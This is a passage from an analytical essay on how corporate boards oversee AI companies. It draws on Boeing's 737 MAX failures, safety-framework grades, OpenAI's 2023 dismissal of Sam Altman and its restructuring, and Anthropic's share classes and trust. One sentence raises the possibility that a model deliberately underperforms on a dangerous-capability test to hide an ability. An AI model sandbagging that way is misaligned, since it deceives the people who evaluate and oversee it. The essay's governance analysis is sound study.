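The directors avoided a trial by agreeing to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. It came to about 1% of the more than $22 billion that Boeing estimated the crashes had cost it by 2020. The victims' families had to seek compensation in other ways, including through a $500 million fund that Boeing set up under an agreement with the Justice Department.

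Zurn acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the primary victims, but the oversight duty exists to protect the company and its shareholders. The duty helps the public when an accident would also be ruinous for the company, as at Boeing, but much less when the company would still profit overall despite the harm.

The shortcut discussed earlier is worth $1.5 billion on average to an AI company's owners and costs outsiders $10 billion. A board could study the test results, record a thorough discussion and approve it. If the shortcut broke no law, the directors would have met their oversight duty. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, states that the duty "requires attention without specifying conclusions".

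The presentation argues that AI companies are taking on the kind of mission-critical safety risks that Strine described. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user, and a board can't dismiss a verdict like that as an ordinary business risk. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so it could launch before a competitor. Both cases involve harm to individual customers, who can sue. The threat of lawsuits gives boards a weaker incentive to monitor the most extreme risks, because a company ruined by such a disaster could pay little in damages.

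### Why boards miss danger

Directors depend on managers for information, and any layer of management can fail to pass on a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer's warning has to go through four layers, each of which passes it on with probability 0.7. The board hears it with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. If engineers also have a direct channel to the board that works half the time, the board misses the warning only when both routes fail. That happens with probability 0.76 × 0.5, or 38%, so the board hears the warning 62% of the time. Without that channel, raising each layer's probability to 0.8 would increase the board's chance of hearing the warning only to 41%.

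The calculation assumes that the two routes fail independently, but employees who fear losing their jobs may keep quiet on both. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe such a fear in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. After OpenAI dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff, they wrote directly to the board's safety committee that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They were in a dispute with the company and were giving their own side of it. Still, a direct channel does little to help the board if employees use it only after they have been fired.

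A board also needs enough expertise to notice what a report leaves out. Many of Boeing's directors were political insiders or executives with a financial background, and one former director said that the board had no tools to oversee safety. On an AI company's board, directors might learn that a new model scored low on a test of its ability to help with bioweapons. They need to know to ask whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out and whether the model deliberately underperformed, because either problem could hide a dangerous ability.

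Boards also have little time. In December 2018, Boeing's board allotted five minutes to the 737 MAX, too little for anyone to challenge the chief executive's account. The board first examined the software critically in April 2019, after the second crash, at a meeting where it spent about two and a quarter hours on the plane. AI developers may release several models in a year, so a board that meets every few months can easily learn about a decision after managers have made it.

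Personal and financial ties make directors reluctant to challenge management. W.J. Rankin, a Blue Bell director, had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to chief financial officer. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. He had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, but Strine thought that suing the chief executive was much harder. Directors without such ties may still not want to seem disloyal. When Collins proposed his meeting on safety at Boeing, after 346 deaths, he worried about giving the impression that the board had lost confidence in management.

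Most boards have no staff of their own to check what managers tell them about safety. Outside auditors check a company's accounts and report to a committee of directors, but Boeing's directors had no similar check on aircraft safety. The heads of engineering and safety in its commercial division first presented to the board in April 2019, and they too worked for management. More meeting time would not have helped much if the board had spent it on longer presentations from the same people.

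The evidence for these causes comes mainly from lawsuits after disasters. It shows how boards can fail, but not how often boards with the same weaknesses avoid an accident, or which weakness matters most.

### What AI companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for safeguards against such failures in the safety frameworks published by twelve AI companies. These frameworks set out which AI capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, graded each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored vague wording such as "we may consider" lower than a firm commitment.

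Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, and the combined score was 75%. Most companies had not adopted, or at least had not written down, better practices that some of their peers already used.

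The table shows the scores of the five companies that the researchers considered to be at the frontier.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 0% |

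Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored well for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic received partial credit because its directors approved the policy and received safety reports, although they had no designated risk committee. Anthropic was the only company with a well-defined senior executive role for AI risk, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion.

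These are grades for documents, and a company may have better safeguards than it publishes or ignore the ones it has promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. Boeing's paperwork was also misleading. Before the crashes, it had an audit committee responsible for risk, a chief compliance officer who reported to that committee, and a yearly review of the company's main risks, but none of these covered aircraft safety.

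The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's grade is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

Even so, the documents have some legal force, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. The law may also strengthen the oversight duty, since the judges in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases relied partly on the fact that both companies worked in regulated industries. A director who never asks whether the company is following its framework now risks overlooking a breach of the law.

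### The safety committees

OpenAI has the most clearly defined committee. Its Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee oversees safety and security practices across the whole company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. In 2024 the other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, according to Fortune (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year. It still had four members in November 2025, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined in September 2026.

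The committee can demand information from OpenAI's executives, and the company's framework allows the board to reverse their decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee could halt a release it considered unsafe, and according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), the committee has the final say on new models. Kolter described its power more mildly in an interview published by Fortune (2025), saying that it could "request delays" until OpenAI had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

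On paper, this is much more than Boeing's directors had before 2019. The committee has a clear subject, includes at least two members with technical expertise, and excludes the chief executive. But outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever opposed the company, and a formal power may be unenforceable when contested, as the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 showed.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and did not present his appointment as a reason for reassurance.

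Other companies have different arrangements or describe them less clearly. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic sent its safety reports to the full board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Employees could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to the directors. Google DeepMind's framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and Meta's mentioned a group of executives instead of a board committee. Microsoft has an internal council on responsible AI that meets quarterly and reports through the chief executive to a board committee. The directors therefore get regular reports, but the chief executive can shape what they hear.

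### Would a more active board decide better?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that stronger boards would help. Directors will always know less about a model than the people who built it. They might delay safe products while missing dangerous ones. The law adds to this risk, because a board that fears a lawsuit has an incentive to produce minutes and reports even if nobody learns from them.

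The objection is a serious one, and a hypothetical example shows when it is right. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, one of which is dangerous. A safety committee has a 50% chance of stopping the dangerous release, but it also wrongly delays five of the 99 safe ones, at a cost of $200 million each. The five delays cost $1 billion, so the committee is worth having if the dangerous release would do more than $2 billion of harm. If the directors on the committee cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones, and so have only a 5% chance of stopping the dangerous release, the harm would have to exceed $20 billion to justify the same delays.

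Even the clumsy committee could pass this test if the harm at stake were catastrophic. But most harms are smaller, and stopping a dangerous model helps only if the company uses the delay to fix the model. The example therefore suggests that expert directors with their own sources of information are better than directors who are merely active.

There is little direct evidence that active boards make safer decisions. Collins believed that starting every meeting with safety had mattered at Medtronic, but admitted that the effect was hard to quantify. Members of Boeing's new committee gave it little of their time. More than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions in 2019 had only one director present.

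The objection is much stronger against a board that insists on approving every technical choice than against one that only insists on hearing bad news. Blue Bell's directors could have received the listeria results without delaying any shipments of ice cream, and Boeing's could have asked an outside engineer about the software while the aircraft kept flying. Acting on what they learned might have been expensive, but the directors would at least have known what they were deciding.

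## The failed dismissal of Sam Altman at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and most of them had given up their seats. The Boeing case does not show whether a board can make such a decision last, because Boeing's directors did not try to replace their chief executive between the two crashes. No founder had a voting majority at OpenAI and no shareholder could remove its directors, so Altman's dismissal is the main test of whether a board with full legal power can use it.

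### The board and its powers

OpenAI had six directors in early November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher whose work, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, mostly concerns catastrophic risks from AI.

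These six ran a nonprofit that controlled the whole business, including the for-profit subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion. At a trial in 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs. Piedmont Exedra reported his view that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Elon Musk's lawyers paid Schizer for his opinion, but the law firm that OpenAI's next board hired also concluded that the directors had acted within their powers.

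Altman had no block of votes to counter this. He has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, although Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run.

The three outside directors needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever supplied it. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which became the case after several directors left.

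### From the memo to the reinstatement

In the autumn of 2023 the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. It began by charging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email and did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

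On November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day and announced publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. He had chaired the board but had not known what the other directors were doing, according to Fortune (2024).

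Altman says that on Saturday, November 18, the board asked him to come back. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the talks soon ended. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that his colleagues were much more supportive. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly disputed this.

On Sunday the directors announced that they stood by their decision, and they chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between that evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on a new line-up. He and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that it would not work.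 Although Altman had been dismissed and Microsoft, an investor, had no vote on the board, both were by then negotiating over who should sit on it.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Staff sent the board a letter threatening to accept. Early counts found nearly 670 signatures, and Field reports more than 750 within days. Murati signed first. By Monday morning Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, had signed too.

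The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday, November 21. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman returned as chief executive but not yet as a director. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. Altman and Taylor promised staff an independent review. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman later testified that he had made the old board's departure a condition of his return and wanted a board that was "stable" and "would work with me".

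### What the witnesses said under oath

Much of this became public only because Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. Former directors and executives testified in person or in recorded depositions in May 2026.

Several of these witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever had founded competing companies. Shivon Zilis, a director until earlier in 2023, works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Sutskever also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI, since his stake was worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

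The best-supported complaint concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of it from social media, as Daily Journal reported. She had already said this on a podcast, according to Fortune (2024). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports her testimony slightly differently, saying she found out after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both versions, management had not told her. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

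Many boards would not expect to hear about every product in advance, but OpenAI's directors had a better claim to know because their job was to judge whether the company was developing AI for the benefit of humanity.

Two other complaints concern the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up, separate from the board of directors, to review potentially risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the panel's approval. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* says the release took place in India and lists it among the warning signs before the dismissal. Press accounts disagree about the details, and one connects India with the later GPT-4 Turbo instead. Since Microsoft made the release, the episode counts against Altman mainly if he knew about it and kept it from the directors.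 The related claim that directors received false information about which GPT-4 features had safety approval comes from the press rather than from testimony. It appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the panel's review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model.

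McCauley also testified that Altman had wrongly claimed a legal exemption. Toner, however, said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, which conflicts with Murati's account. Sutskever included the story in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he had heard it from Murati and did not know whether the review took place. The evidence that Altman made a false statement therefore depends mostly on Murati's account, and the evidence that the model was not reviewed is even weaker. Murati also described the difference between Altman's and Kwon's accounts as "misalignment", so the two may have misunderstood each other.

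Schizer, asked to assume the allegation was true, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley said it mattered to her as a director because the nonprofit board supervised the business mainly by relying on what the company told it, and she no longer trusted what she heard. She also accused Altman of misleading another director about whether she wanted Toner off the board.

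Zilis described unease over a plan to buy power from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. This complaint is weaker because both men had disclosed the interest and neither voted on the deal.

Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. According to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026), he admitted that he had occasionally lied. He also doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason for dismissing him, pointing out that "they asked me to come back the next morning".

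### The WilmerHale review and the verdict

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

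That last finding is narrow, because a board can dismiss a chief executive for poor judgment, or because it no longer believes him, even when his conduct does not force it to. The committee nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board along with three new directors. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, so their conclusion calls for some caution, although Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

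The finding on product safety is compatible with the testimony about skipped reviews if the directors did not think any particular model was dangerous, but no longer trusted Altman to tell them if one was. Murati made a similar distinction when she called her criticism "completely management related". The dismissal was therefore not an attempt to stop a dangerous model, and it cannot show how staff or Microsoft would have reacted to such an attempt.

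The jury in Musk's case did not settle the matter either. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. The jury did not decide whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether OpenAI's safety practices were adequate. Even a verdict on the substance of Musk's claims would mainly have concerned how charitable assets were used, including in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and not whether dismissing Altman was wise.

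### Three explanations of the failure

One reading is that the board was right about Altman but powerless to remove him. The speed of the reversal fits this reading. Hundreds of employees had a new employer waiting, and Altman and Nadella could reject the board's proposals although neither had a vote. Sutskever's change of sides also fits, because he did not change his mind about Altman. He still told the court in 2026 that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

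The directors still had some power. They kept Altman out for four days and appointed two interim chief executives. In the final deal they kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman off it for more than three months and secured an investigation. They could also have refused to reinstate Altman and let the staff leave. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission.

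A second reading is that the board was right to dismiss Altman but did it badly. WilmerHale's criticisms support this, and so does Sutskever, who said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. His memo named people the board might want to talk to, but he knew of no discussion about following up with them. He had not checked Murati's stories with the others involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

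The directors also misjudged Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive. She pressed them for a fuller justification. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati would not tell her own team how much her complaints had influenced the decision. Toner added that Murati was waiting to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If the board had secured Murati's public support before it acted, or chosen someone else, staff might have had a leader to rally around.

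Better preparation would have carried its own risk, because more interviews would have given Altman more chance to find out and organise his defence. A fuller explanation might not have won people over either, since Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone and both signed the letter. Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive because "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

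The board may also have been wrong. Much of the evidence was second-hand, and Murati, who supplied most of it, did not want Altman to go. She said the panel did review the disputed model. Nearly all the staff wanted Altman back, and he wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers. The new board unanimously backed him after seeing the review. Someone who worries that mission-driven boards can overreach could cite the dismissal as an example.

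But anyone who accepts this reading has to explain why Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had worked with Altman in different roles, all described him under oath as misleading. The letter is poor evidence against their testimony, because most of the people who signed it had not seen the memo and had other reasons to want Altman back. OpenAI's later commercial success does not show that its directors could believe what he told them.

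The evidence best supports a mixture of the first two explanations. The directors had reasonable grounds for distrust, though weaker grounds for some of their charges, and they made avoidable mistakes. But Murati and Sutskever changed sides, which suggests that even a well-run dismissal might have failed. It is less clear whether removing Altman was the right remedy. The directors could first have demanded direct access to staff and the review panel's records, then dismissed him if he refused.

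### Legal authority and effective authority

OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but it lacked effective authority, the ability to make a decision that other people will carry out and that will last.

Whether a board should dismiss a chief executive depends partly on how likely the dismissal is to destroy the company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the directors count a successful change of chief executive as a gain of 10 for the mission and the collapse of the company as a loss of 50. If the probability of collapse is *p*, dismissal is worthwhile when 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 50*p*, or when *p* is below one in six.

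WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, so on Friday they presumably thought this risk, *p*, was small. By Monday it was clearly much larger. The directors could therefore justify dismissing Altman on Friday and reinstating him on Tuesday without changing their low opinion of him. Anyone who can raise *p* has power over the board, whatever the bylaws say, and at OpenAI four things raised it.

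The first was the staff's shares. The dismissal coincided with a planned tender offer, in which employees could sell their shares for cash. Suppose an employee expects to get $1 million for her shares if Altman returns and $200,000 if he does not. If her signature raises the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, signing is worth $800 to her (0.001 × $800,000). Every colleague who signs also makes the company less likely to survive without him, which gives the next person more reason to sign. Some employees surely signed out of loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly, but we cannot tell from the letter how many did.

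Threatening to resign is usually risky because the employer may accept the resignation. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk for the employees who signed, by promising them jobs at one of the world's richest companies with the same colleagues and the same boss.

The offer also weakened the case for letting OpenAI collapse, because the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say. If the staff had instead dispersed or given up AI research, the directors could have argued that no OpenAI was better than a badly led one. With the offer in place, a board that cared only about its mission could have decided that reinstating Altman was safer.

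OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Altman testified that Microsoft's investments had given OpenAI the capacity to build frontier models. If the board had fallen out with Microsoft, it would have had to find another supplier, and probably few staff would have remained to use the new computing power. OpenAI's directors had helped create this dependence earlier in 2023, when they approved a contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Zilis voted for it. The board could still dismiss the chief executive, but the contract greatly increased the harm that doing so could cause OpenAI.

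Finally, the directors said almost nothing about their reasons. Their announcement accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, so staff, customers and investors had to guess. The directors' evidence came from serving executives, and they may also have feared being sued, which could explain their silence. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman. But Altman was free to speak to everyone, and McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that he and Brockman were phoning employees to describe "an evil coup".

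Before they acted, the directors could have prepared an explanation with a few examples they had checked themselves. Employees would then have had something to weigh against the value of their shares. Even so, the explanation might not have saved the board's decision, since the directors could not have changed the employees' financial stake in the company or OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft in a weekend.

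## Boards and trusts meant to put the mission before profit

The directors who dismissed Altman were what Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call mission guardians. These are directors or trustees who do not answer to investors and may put a company's mission before its profit. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

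### Too little or too much

People who install guardians believe that a company should partly serve society, that directors chosen by investors will not ensure this, and that guardians can act on society's behalf. The last belief is doubtful because society cannot dismiss the guardians, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity without an agreed way to measure that benefit. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals".

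An override clause, also called a kill switch or failsafe, addresses part of this problem by letting a large majority of shareholders remove or disempower the guardians. But it also weakens the guardians. Suppose, hypothetically, that removing them would cost investors $5 billion in lost trust among staff and customers. Investors would then accept a delay that costs them $3 billion, but not one that costs $20 billion. Guardians who understand this can insist only on delays that cost investors less than removing them would, and the models most worth delaying may be among the most profitable.

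Without the clause, the guardians can insist on the $20 billion delay, but nobody can stop them if their reason is foolish.

### OpenAI after October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials have legal powers to protect charitable assets.

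The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The Foundation can appoint all of the company's directors and remove them at any time, a right that does not depend on the size of its stake.

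The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan in return for several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It can require precautions and halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
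- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law, which requires directors to balance the mission against profit. A director of OpenAI Group would break a specific commitment by approving a dangerous release to please investors. But only the attorneys general and the Foundation are well placed to enforce that commitment, and they would first have to learn the director's motive.

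The third condition addresses an obvious weakness, the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. To discipline the company's directors, nearly all of the Foundation's directors would have had to discipline themselves. Two separate directors can object on the record, but they cannot outvote the others.

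The Foundation also has a financial interest. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. It plans to fund its charitable work from that stake, so its directors could sincerely believe that a higher share price serves humanity by funding medical research. That makes it harder for them to turn down profit than it would be for the directors of a body with no shares.

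People who buy shares in OpenAI's planned listing would get a claim on its profits but no say over its directors, unless OpenAI first changed the Foundation's rights. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI's guardians remain fully insulated from investors, and that this insulation was hard to undo because OpenAI began as a regulated charity.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each and expects to keep about $117 billion after expenses, including money from a private sale to seven technology companies.

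Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), which began the company's listing, sets out five classes of shares that divide the power to choose directors between the founders and a trust.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | No set end |
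| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No | When fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No | No set end |
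| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No | Not tied to the founders' departure |

There is only one Class F share and one Class T share. The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders can win that vote by themselves. The trust fills the other four, although one of those seats requires additional approval.

Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F vote. If only three founders remained, two could direct it. Lichtenberg explains that when the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The founders keep this power even if they sell or give away their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

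Once the Class F share lapses, the general vote passes to ordinary shareholders, but they will not get control of the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms.

Anthropic's trust has no owners. It exists to make directors weigh the public interest properly when the company's decisions could have effects far beyond it, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. One of the five trustee seats was empty when the prospectus appeared. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic noted when Bernanke joined.

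Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Stock exchange rules would normally keep executives off that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is a member. She has no vote on the choice of trustees, but she will hear about candidates before they are appointed.

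It is much less clear who can overrule the trustees. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement presented it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a way to give experts in AI and ethics a board majority over time. The original design also let large majorities of shareholders override the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

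In the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported that the trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026. The writer found no override in the company's charter at that time and inferred that it must be in the agreement. After reading the October filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders would presumably need the employees' Class E votes. On that reading, the main danger to the trust's independence now comes from inside the company. Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of the stock, have no general vote.

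### A disputed release at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic has finished a profitable new model, and some tests suggest the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The safety staff want a three-month delay, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thinks the tests are misleading and wants to release it.

The decision starts with him and his managers. The trustees have no direct say because the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust stops them through the directors it elects.

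The safety staff would therefore need to reach the board, which has a safety and risk committee. In October, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both. If they agree with the safety staff, they can ask the full board to order a delay.

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, so its directors can win if all four vote together. In early October, however, one of their seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including both Amodeis. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could usually break a tie, so the vacancy would have let Dario Amodei release the model over the objections of every director the trust had chosen.

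If all four seats are filled but one of the trust's directors sides with Amodei, the trustees can remove that director and elect another. But they would first have to find out about the dispute, agree and recruit a replacement, and the company could release the model in the meantime. The old charter required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Similar notice of risky releases would help.

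Suppose the board orders the delay. The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors. They could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, or threaten to leave, which would put the directors in the position OpenAI's board was in after dismissing Altman. The delay could also cost the founders money, but not the trustees. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so a 5% drop in the $83 share price would cost each about $1 billion on paper, although their pledges would reduce their personal loss to about $200 million.

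Suppose instead that Amodei wants the delay and investors are furious. They cannot elect any director without the founders' consent, and the suppliers with Class N shares cannot vote. A lawsuit over how the directors balanced profit and mission would probably fail if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. Some suppliers could still pressure Anthropic through contracts that control when it can draw on financing, though Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them this way.

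The structure thus strongly protects founders who want to be careful, but it gives weaker protection against founders who do not. That protection depends on filled seats, prompt information and employees who do not side with the founders. The trust's directors might also prefer the release. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the experience of its trustees and their directors is mostly outside AI.

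### The drift towards profit

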